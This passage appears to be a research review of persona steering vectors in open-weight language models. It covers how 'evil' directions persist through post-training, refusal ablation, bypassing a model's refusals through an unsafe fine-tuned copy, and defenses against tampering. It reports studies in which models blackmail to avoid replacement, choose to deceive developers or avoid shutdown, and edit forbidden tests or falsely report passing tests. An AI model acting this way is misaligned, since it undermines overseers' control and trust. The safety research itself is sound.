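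OLMo's post-training has three stages, and the researchers tested the vectors after each. The first stage trains the model on example conversations. The evil vector had a larger effect after this stage than before it, but the researchers think the increase is probably a measurement artifact. The second stage, direct preference optimization, shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The evil vector lost much of its effect during this stage. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced the effect only slightly more. After all three stages, adding the vector still made the model more evil.

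The villain direction may still work after preference training because that training only adjusts how the model behaves from its ordinary activations. It trains the model to avoid the villain persona, but doesn't train the later layers to handle activations to which someone has added the villain direction.

Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is a partial exception. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on it, evil vectors from snapshots before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect on the finished chat model. This is odd, because post-training otherwise suppressed personas less in Apertus than in OLMo, and rudeness and sycophancy vectors from the same snapshots mostly kept working.

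The Apertus result applies only to old vectors. Vectors from later snapshots generally steered the finished model better, and someone who has the finished weights doesn't need a direction from halfway through pretraining. If a developer could deliberately reproduce whatever happened to Apertus, it might be the beginning of a defense.

### A model that would not supply the examples

Safety training can also make the direction harder to find. Zeng and colleagues needed villainous answers to average, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write any. Qwen3-8B, the other model in their study, wrote them, so this obstacle depends on how a developer has trained the model.

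Researchers computed the vector from a less safe version of gpt-oss-20b, which somebody else had fine-tuned and published, instead of the original. That version's villainous answers averaged 56 out of 100 for evil and its harmless ones averaged 4, which was enough contrast to compute a vector. The researchers then added this vector to the original gpt-oss-20b without changing its weights. At the most effective setting they tried, the original model's answers averaged 61.6 for evil, with a spread of 44.4.

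If the spread is the standard deviation across answers, it is close to the largest value possible. On a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 61.6 allows a standard deviation of at most √(61.6 × 38.4) ≈ 48.6, and only if every answer scores either 0 or 100. So most answers were probably either very evil or hardly evil at all, with more of the first kind.

Some of the harmless answers were refusals that began in the model's reasoning. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to consult safety policies in the reasoning it writes before answering. In some cases the steered model began reasoning towards something harmful, noted this in its reasoning and went back to following policy. The reasoning therefore gave some protection even with the vector active throughout, but Zeng and colleagues describe these cases without counting them, so it isn't clear how much.

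The score of 62 is uncertain because the experiment had no random-vector control and gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers. Without the control, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the vector's content. Random directions did almost nothing in the OLMo tests and in three of Vetter and colleagues' models, so a random vector is unlikely to have produced a score this high, but none of those models was gpt-oss-20b. In a check on a third model, gpt-oss-20b's scores rose and fell much as GPT-4.1-mini's did, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an independent judge to rule out bias.

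Even allowing for these problems, the experiment shows that a model's refusal to play a villain blocks one way of measuring the direction but doesn't remove it. Keeping the direction secret doesn't help much either, because others can find it using a less safe version of the same model. Cao and colleagues also got their vectors from fine-tuned versions. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control whether such versions exist.

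### Removing the villain from the training data

If personas form in pretraining, the natural place to prevent them is the pretraining data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

The best evidence that filtering can survive tampering concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents and, in one version, a small classifier reviewed some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the models did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas defenses added after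 pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

They also attacked the activations, using perturbations optimized to make the model answer biology questions correctly. Of their tests, this is the closest to steering. Filtering resisted this attack well when the model had to assess each possible answer separately, but the attack was surprisingly effective on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They suspect that it improved the model's guessing rather than recovering any biology knowledge. All their tests targeted knowledge, and none added a persona.

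Filtering villains out of the pretraining data might not stop steering from bringing one out, even though steering can't retrieve a fact that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, and that it fails for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise knowledge. When they fine-tuned another research group's models, the ones pretrained on data filtered for harmful content in general did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

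A malicious persona looks much more like a propensity than a fact about viruses. It would also be very hard to filter out of training data, because villains appear in novels, court reports, history books and forum arguments. A model trained without this material might be worse at recognizing malice in requests. Some researchers have found that models trained on harmful text can be safer than models trained without it, and have proposed that a model may need to understand bad behavior to avoid it.

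A narrower filter might be more practical. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed documents about AI, including stories about evil machines, which made up about 9% of their pretraining documents. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. A third model, trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, chose it 9% of the time.

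Stories about bad AI contribute to bad behavior, but removing them left most of the tendency in place, and adding good examples helped far more. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples.

These figures describe how a model behaves without steering. Tice and colleagues mention that others could study steering with the models they released. Their most relevant result is that their pretraining method did not prevent emergent misalignment. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona direction is largely responsible for emergent misalignment. If the same is true of these much smaller models, a malicious character was still available in them, however well they scored on the questions.

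Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to build in the desired character from the start of pretraining. They took a written list of values, had another model write short first-person comments applying those values, and inserted the comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The largest models had three billion parameters. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, these models chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than ordinarily trained models. Neither filtering out harmful documents nor adding the comments only towards the end of pretraining gave such an improvement.

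In tampering tests, refusal ablation destroyed the refusals of every model tested, and the models with the built-in character lost the most. It also weakened their values, but they still made better choices than the ordinary models. Further training on harmless chemistry material had a similar effect. On one test of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The advantage in values shrank but remained. Mixing in a little of the original safety data restored both the refusals and the advantage in values.

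This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to make a good character last, because values evidently survive some tampering that refusals don't. But the tampering did not include adding a persona direction, and there are two reasons to doubt that the values would survive that. First, the method adds a good character to the many that a model learns in pretraining, but does nothing to remove the bad ones. Second, Minder and colleagues suggest that an "alignment paradox" may explain why their models lost so much under refusal ablation. Better training may give a model a sharper internal representation of harmful behavior, which is easier to find and exploit. If that is right, training a model thoroughly in good values could also make its villain direction sharper, though nobody has measured whether it does.

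### Training a model to withstand tampering

Other defenses start from a finished model and try to make it hard to corrupt. They are mostly designed to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two of them, TAR and SEAM, which assume that an attacker has to train harmful abilities into the model. The protected models were vulnerable to refusal ablation and to prefilling (where the user writes the opening words of the model's answer), neither of which involves training.

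The paper proposes ART, a defense that developers can apply on top of the others. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, combining ART with TAR protected better against both fine-tuning and refusal ablation than the alternatives did. These comparisons didn't test attacks that add a persona direction. Still, the failure of TAR and SEAM is a bad sign. Steering, like refusal ablation, doesn't involve training, so a defense that works by making fine-tuning difficult has no obvious way to interfere with it.

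Two older methods act directly on activations. Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to its usual ones, which should make the later layers unable to use them. Latent adversarial training is more relevant here, because the developer disturbs the activations in ways that provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway. In principle, the disturbances could include persona directions, so that the model learns to stay polite even with a villain vector added.

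O'Brien and colleagues tested both methods on biology knowledge. The methods worked well against some attacks, and combining them with data filtering worked better than either approach alone. But fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia-style text quickly undid the protection in models trained on unfiltered data. A model trained to ignore villain vectors might lose that ability just as easily, perhaps when a user fine-tunes it only to adapt it for office work.

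These defenses are hard to compare because researchers rarely test them in the same way. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their metrics. It provides a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with defenses. Its software can alter a model's activations during use as well as its weights, so a test with persona directions would fit, although most of the attacks the paper describes are forms of fine-tuning.

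### Models that notice or resist steering

A model that can detect steering might be able to protect itself against it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training data, named the right concept 71% of the time, and produced no false alarms. Before training, none of the seven detected more than about 8%.

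The training made the models easier to steer. In one test, the researchers asked factual questions and added a vector pointing towards a particular wrong answer. These are the shares of trials in which the model gave that wrong answer, averaged over several strengths:

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
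| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the explanation is that an untrained model often produces nonsense under strong steering, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer the vector pushed them towards. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also think that the ability to report a vector is separate from the process that writes the answer, so noticing the vector doesn't cancel it.

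They found the same pattern with harmful requests. When they added a vector that makes a model more compliant to Qwen 2.5 32B, the version with detection training complied more often than the original at every strength, by at least 32 percentage points. Much of this gap came from the fine-tuning itself, because even without the vector the trained version complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original.

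The tests covered vectors for concepts, wrong answers and compliance, but not personas. The detectors recognized only vectors that pointed in similar directions to those used in training and missed almost all others of the same size, so it is uncertain whether they would detect a villain vector. Even if they did, it might not matter much, because the detector outputs a sentence addressed to the user, and in cases of misuse the user is the person who added the vector.

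Models can resist steering without special training, but they rarely do. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It started writing about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake and returned to probability. Llama recovered openly like this in 3.8% of nearly 4,900 steered answers, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in almost 7,900 trials.

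Instructing the large model to watch for drifting off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts succeeded no more often than before. Neither method would do much to protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs it also writes the instructions and can fine-tune it again.

A more basic reason to doubt that this would work against a persona is that a persona's harmful answers can be on topic. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself between 7% and 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model had. Reading its own irrelevant text is apparently enough to make a model start again. But a villain who is asked for a quick way to make money answers the question, so the model would have to object to the answer's content instead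 of its subject. The steered gpt-oss-20b sometimes did this in its written reasoning, but OpenAI had trained it to check its reasoning against safety policies. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful content as an open question.

They also point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering. If a developer built a model that resisted every added vector, it would presumably resist subtraction too, and the developer could no longer use persona directions to suppress bad behavior.

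## How does adding a persona compare with removing refusal?

Refusal ablation makes a model stop declining harmful requests and seems to leave the rest of the assistant mostly unchanged. Adding a persona direction changes the character the model plays, and may leave many refusals in place. The evidence only partly supports this contrast, because adding a vector for almost anything, even a data format, can also weaken a model's refusals. No published study appears to have compared refusal ablation with a malicious persona on the same model using the same tests, so most of the comparison relies on separate experiments.

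### What refusal ablation did to 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested refusal ablation on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction whose removal stopped most refusals. Removing it from Llama 3 8B cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that a separate model judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

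Ablation hardly reduced the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. The only consistent drop was on a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

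A harmless request produces little activation along the refusal direction, so erasing that direction changes almost nothing, whereas adding or subtracting a fixed vector disturbs harmless requests as much as harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues compared erasing the refusal direction with subtracting it in Llama 3 8B, and both cut refusals to 1%. But subtracting it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its prediction error from 2.35 to 2.47, while erasing it raised the error only to 2.36. Adding a persona direction also applies a fixed vector, so it probably does more damage than erasing the refusal direction for the same reason.

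The evidence that the assistant's character survives ablation is much more limited. Arditi and colleagues describe it as preliminary, and it comes from Llama 3 8B alone. On a sample of harmless requests, the altered model's answers were almost indistinguishable from the original's. When asked which of five requests it should reject, the altered model picked the same three as the original, although its reasons no longer made sense. It still described itself as an assistant that refuses such requests, and apparently had no information about the change.

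These checks would catch a model that had become rude or strange, but they don't include questions that expose a misaligned character, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Ablation can affect more than refusals, since it weakened the built-in values of the models that Minder and colleagues trained.

### What the refusal direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. It might be "decline this" or "this is dangerous". The difference matters for the comparison because a model that no longer recognizes danger has changed more than one that recognizes it and helps anyway.

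Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode harmfulness and refusal along different directions. They gave a model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the instruction could cause harm and had the model answer either "No" or "Certainly". An unaltered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so the model now treated the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No".

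They take the second result to mean that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the online summary of the work, objected that a push towards refusing might also produce the word "No", so the answer could stay "No" whether or not the judgment had changed. The researchers replied that the direction does seem to work in this shallow way, by prompting words of refusal. That explanation is plausible, but it means the test can't show that the judgment stayed the same.

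Other results better support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal representation of their harmfulness. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, also suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction and attempts to make models safer by tying the two directions together. If refusal ablation works the same way, the ablated model still represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. Nobody in these studies asked an ablated model the follow-up question, so this remains an inference.

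Models can also refuse in more than one way. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as declining to help with crime, declining a task that the model can't do and asking for missing information. They used three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most pairs of directions overlapped by 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones. The directions differed much more in how they made the models refuse than in how often. For instance, one made the model talk about not being human, while another made it cite the law.

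Removing refusal had less uniform effects. After Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. In a pooled test, erasing that direction eliminated at most 14% of refusals, whereas erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together eliminated between 70% and 87%. The 14% figure is surprising because one of the three models was Llama 3 8B, in which Arditi and colleagues had removed nearly all refusals with one direction. The mix of requests in the pooled test may explain some of the gap. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, with many smaller parts that set the style. So refusals can be controlled roughly as if they were a single direction, although models represent them in a more complex way.

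### A barrier and a character

Removing a model's refusals and adding a villainous persona differ most in their effect on how the model answers harmless requests. Llama 3 70B with refusal ablated wrote a blackmail message because Arditi and colleagues asked for one. GPT-4o with the toxic persona recommended crimes to people who had asked for ordinary advice, but it complied with openly harmful requests hardly more often than before.

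*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that a model steered towards an evil persona never tried to persuade users on plainly harmful topics, while a model fine-tuned on an evil character's answers tried 82% of the time. Something evidently still held the steered model back. But vectors for flattery and for making up facts had similar effects to the evil one, so the steering may not have made the model's persona very evil in the first place.

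*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) separates willingness to help from malice more directly, using a direction that strengthens whatever character a model is already playing. Without the direction, a model instructed to be evil rejected the role and complied with none of the most harmful requests. With the direction added, it took up the role and complied with 95% of them. The ordinary Assistant complied with 45% under the same intervention, but its evilness score stayed at the bottom of the scale.

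Persona and refusal directions can conflict within a single answer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested defenses against jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a role for the model to play. Strengthening the refusal direction made 169 of 200 answers open with a refusal, up from 13, but 28 answers refused at first and then complied. Strengthening it further only garbled the text. Also suppressing the role's direction reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 17.5%. The combined method was less effective in a second model, Mistral-7B, where it reduced the success rate from 86% to 51%. The persona and refusal directions had an overlap of −0.30, so they were partly opposed but mostly distinct.

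### A persona that removes refusals

The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They computed a direction for a compliant persona, one that gives people what they ask for without warnings, and added it to two models. They then sorted the answers to 313 forbidden requests into three groups:

| Model | Condition | Refused | Complied | Broken or incoherent |
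|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsteered | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Compliant persona added | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

Adding a persona to Llama reduced refusals about as much as ablation does, but more than half of the answers were useless. Measuring refusals alone would have made the two methods look equally effective. One automatic judge flagged about 42% of the answers as unsafe, but that figure is uncertain because another judge, which scores how much real harm an answer contains, gave them an average of only 0.07 out of 1.

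Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts as a gate. The model still works out that it should refuse, and the persona prevents it from saying so. They offer two kinds of evidence, and both need some care. The first is that the compliant direction overlapped with the refusal direction by only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it should not simply cancel the refusal. But the change that steering makes along the refusal direction r is

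(h + a·v) · r − h · r = a × (v · r)

and v · r is the overlap when both directions have length 1. At a strength of 5, an overlap of −0.18 lowers the refusal component by 0.9. Whether that matters depends on how large the component was to begin with, so a small overlap doesn't rule out cancellation when the push is strong.

The second is that refusals returned when they erased the persona direction inside the steered model, but not when they erased a random direction. In Llama the refusal rate recovered to 96.8%, but they erased the direction at the point where they had added it, which does little more than undo the addition. Erasing it somewhat later, after the model had processed the altered activations, is more informative. Refusals then recovered to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen, which suggests that the persona was still suppressing them at that stage.

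Zhong and Li chose a persona defined by compliance, so its compliance is not very surprising. A villain persona would not necessarily comply. Their main experiment also doesn't compare the persona with refusal ablation, because it only adds the refusal direction back.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

Vectors that have nothing to do with compliant or wicked personas can also weaken refusals, so the effect is not always part of the character. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that a company might make for its customers' benefit. A vector meant to reduce needless refusals raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. That vector was a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so adding it is nearly the same as refusal ablation. The other vector, which only made the model answer in JSON, a format for structured data, raised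 the harmful share from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B.

Xiong and colleagues think steering toward a file format, which has no character, can prevent refusals by changing the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. A refusal usually begins with an apology, but a JSON file begins with a bracket, and once the model has written the bracket, it tends to continue with the rest of the file. Consistent with this explanation, steering changed the probabilities of the first few words far more than those of later ones.

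Steering a model towards a good character can also make it unsafe. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards 24 personalities built from standard psychological traits, along with a neutral one for comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most dangerous personality was a conscientious and agreeable one. It gave unsafe answers 81.8% of the time, more often than a personality combining narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. When they only described the conscientious personality to the model in words, the rate was 3.8%. Steering may have had a larger effect partly because the direction for conscientiousness points away from refusal in Llama. The same personality was also the worst in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at 60%.

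Steering had little effect on other models. Averaged over all the personalities, it produced unsafe answers 61.8% of the time in Llama, but only 10.8% in Gemma 3 27B and 3.5% in Qwen3.5-27B. In Gemma, the rate stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% for every personality. Yet the same Gemma model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time when Vetter and colleagues added their best feature. The vectors, strengths and questions all differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a model that keeps refusing under one kind of steering may still be easy to turn into a misaligned character with another.

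Accidental loss of refusals like this could account for part of Cao and colleagues' rates.

### Separating the trait from the side effect

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness to test which vectors weaken refusals. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. How nasty a trait was did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a vector for opposing gay rights made models refuse more, even when the request was harmless.

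The overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one of the jailbreaks. Vectors made the models less safe when they pointed away from refusal and safer when they pointed towards it. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

When Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lay along the refusal direction, the changes in safety shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, which suggests that the overlap doesn't cause most of the effect. Overlap can still predict the effect if vectors that overlap with this direction also affect other mechanisms behind refusals. This is likely, because Joad and colleagues found many refusal directions with a shared core.

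In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much further by searching for the harmful part of each vector instead of assuming that it was the refusal direction. They looked for a component whose removal would restore refusals, keep the intended trait and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. These are the average rates of unsafe answers, taken over three traits and seven kinds of test, six of them with jailbreaks:

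| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed from the vector | Harmful component removed from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original vectors' effect on the traits, depending on the model. One of the three traits was a desire for power, which is close to the traits of the misaligned characters in this report. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the original power-seeking vector raised the model's score for that trait by 1.10 on a ten-point scale and its rate of unsafe answers by 8.9 percentage points. The corrected vector raised the trait score by 1.11 but lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 6.8 points compared with no steering. A model can therefore express more desire for power while refusing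 more harmful requests.

This is the best evidence that character and refusal are different things, even though ordinary steering disturbs both. But the separation was imperfect. In a test on Llama, dropping the requirement to keep the trait made the search remove the trait along with the danger, and dropping both safeguards raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points. Li and Kasneci also didn't test an openly malicious persona, where character and refusal may be harder to separate. In Vetter and colleagues' work, the feature behind Gemma 3's 62% responds to text that tries to talk a model into an "uncensored or evil mode", so breaking the rules seems to be part of that character. The correction also only helps someone who wants to keep the refusals, since a person out to misuse a model can use the uncorrected vector.

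### The two interventions side by side

People without access to a model's activations or weights can still describe a character to it in a prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues compared this with steering in four ordinary models, and the prompts produced more unsafe answers in three of them.

Adding a persona makes some answers incoherent even at a well-chosen strength. In tests by Vetter and colleagues, Gemma 3's strongest feature made 9.6% of answers incoherent at its best setting. Three weaker features each made about 12% of answers misaligned and between 2% and 7.5% incoherent. A steered answer can be both evil and fluent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues print one that scored 95 out of 100 for evil and 89 for coherence, though they note that fluency varied.

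| | Refusal ablation | Adding a malicious persona | Head-to-head test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior changed | Stops declining harmful requests; character looked unchanged in a small check | Volunteers malicious opinions and advice; effect on refusals ranges from almost none to large | None; the nearest used a compliant persona |
| Access needed | Activations or weights | Activations or weights | Not needed, since it follows from the methods |
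| Coherence | Answers stay readable | Falls as strength rises | None |
| General ability | Test scores almost unchanged, apart from truthfulness | Seldom measured; GPT-4o got no more facts wrong | None |
| Dependence on strength | No strength to set | High: too little does nothing and too much gives nonsense | None for a persona; one for erasing against subtracting the refusal direction |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for lost refusals, weak for unchanged character | Moderate for misaligned answers, weak for conduct outside short conversations | None |
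| Who would want it | Someone who wants competent help with a forbidden task, or who finds refusals a nuisance | Someone who wants the hostility itself, such as a novelist, a safety researcher or a harasser | None |

The last row is a judgment about motives, based on the rows above. Someone asking a question the model would normally refuse wants a correct and cooperative answer, which an assistant without refusals is more likely to give than a villain persona, whose advice may be meant to hurt the person asking. Ablation is also easier to get right, because it has no strength to tune and is unlikely to garble the text. Adding a persona makes more sense for someone who wants a model to be malicious over many exchanges without having to request each malicious act.

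## What harm could a summoned character do?

A malicious persona is most dangerous to people who didn't choose it. Someone who adds one to a model on their own computer knows what they are talking to, but a stranger does not when the same model is presented to them as a therapist, companion or shop assistant. In experiments, steering has changed how often models cheat and blackmail, and how attached people become to a chatbot. Few of these experiments used an openly malicious persona, and none is evidence that anyone has deployed one against the public.

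### Who picks the character and who meets it

Private users who want forbidden help for themselves have little use for a malicious persona, because refusal ablation is a simpler way to get that help. The main exception is a user who wants to direct hostility at somebody else, though a prompt may be enough for that, without steering. Lu and colleagues include an answer from Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to play a bitter cyberbully, that describes a plan to harass successful people from anonymous accounts.

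An operator (a person or company that runs a model for other people) could give lonely customers a manipulative companion or place a hostile character in an online forum. Refusal ablation is a poor substitute because most customers never make a harmful request. A persona can affect all of them through its answers to ordinary questions.

Operators can also describe the character in a prompt, which is easier than steering, but a customer can sometimes talk the model out of a prompted character. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering to study AI companionship partly because participants' own instructions were less likely to override it than a prompt. Steering can also bring out a character that the model refuses to play on request, as it did with gpt-oss-20b.

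A supplier could instead alter a model and pass it on to operators who don't know about the change. Unlike a prompt, a change to the weights is passed on with the model. Steering normally adds a vector while the model runs, but fine-tuning can build the same vector into the weights. The operator could then write a decent prompt and still expose customers to the persona.

People already share altered models, including the version of gpt-oss-20b from which Zeng and colleagues took their evil vector. Its publisher labeled it openly, so it isn't evidence that suppliers disguise altered models. A dishonest supplier could also give a model a bad character by ordinary fine-tuning, without a persona vector.

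### A bad clinician who sounds kind

The most damaging traits in a deployed model may not sound malicious. Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits, 17 of which describe how a clinician treats a patient. A board-certified psychologist who didn't know the steering results judged seven of these desirable and ten undesirable. The undesirable ones include premature reassurance, excessive validation and boundary-violating intimacy.

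The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b questions that a patient might ask, with and without steering by the vector for each trait. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, out of 100. The researchers counted a trait as already present if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They did the same for nine traits of a good software agent, such as resourcefulness and autonomy.

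| Model | Traits | Already present | Steerable | Did not respond | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 clinician | 6 | 10 | 1 | 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 clinician | 6 | 10 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 agentic | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 agentic | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

Both models already showed six of the clinician traits, all of which the psychologist considered desirable. Zeng and colleagues write that all ten undesirable traits were steerable, but by their own counts only nine seem to have been steerable in each model, because one of the ten steerable traits was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist called desirable in moderation. A different trait failed to respond in each model, so apparently each of the ten undesirable traits was steerable in at least one of them.

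Some traits moved much further than the averages. The vector for enmeshment, where a clinician adopts the patient's perspective, raised the score by 37 points in Qwen3-8B, and the vector for excessive validation raised it by 35 in gpt-oss-20b.

In one test question, a user whose friend has canceled plans again asks whether it would be right to cut the friend off completely. An excessively validating model would tend to agree, whereas a good clinician would accept the hurt feelings but question the conclusion. Boundary-violating intimacy means being overly familiar, disclosing too much and seeking reassurance from the patient. A lonely person might enjoy that, and an operator who earns more from longer conversations would have a reason to provide it. A supplier could also pass off a model that behaves this way as unusually warm, and an operator who read a few sample answers might believe it.

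These are scores for single written answers, and no patients took part. Zeng and colleagues relied on one psychologist. The judge and the lack of a random-vector control are weaknesses here, as they were in the evil-vector experiment. They mention real failures of mental-health chatbots such as Tessa, which was meant for people with eating disorders, but don't attribute those failures to steering.

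The agentic results leave open how competent a model would be with a malicious persona added. Zeng and colleagues added vectors for the agentic traits themselves rather than a malicious persona, and the scores barely moved because they were already high. The questions also asked the models how they would handle a task, without giving them one to carry out. The results do suggest that steering is a poor way to make a model seem more competent.

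### Steering that changes what a model does

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used the model's activations to compute a direction for each emotion. They then tested an early, unreleased version of the model in a simulation where it worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair.

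Without steering, the model blackmailed someone 22% of the time across a set of scenarios like this one. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone, and outsiders can't steer it. But *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar result in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model that chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time without steering. Steering along a direction from calm to desperate could raise or lower that rate. Standard steering methods didn't work with the more obvious choice, a direction for the decision to blackmail.

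Steering can also make a model cheat more often. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, so the honest response was to report failure. Without steering, the model cheated in 41% of runs, usually by editing the tests, which its instructions prohibited. Adding the "going badly" direction raised this to 75% at a low strength and 87% at a higher one.

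The steered model identified the contradiction in the tests as often as before, but stopped trying honest fixes sooner. Its scores on general ability tests stayed roughly the same. The increase in cheating comes from a single task. On the other task used for steering, the model already cheated 97% of the time, so the rate could barely rise. Subtracting the direction on that task cut cheating to 39%, and a stronger subtraction cut it to zero. At that strength, however, the model often reported that tests had passed just after receiving a message that they had failed.

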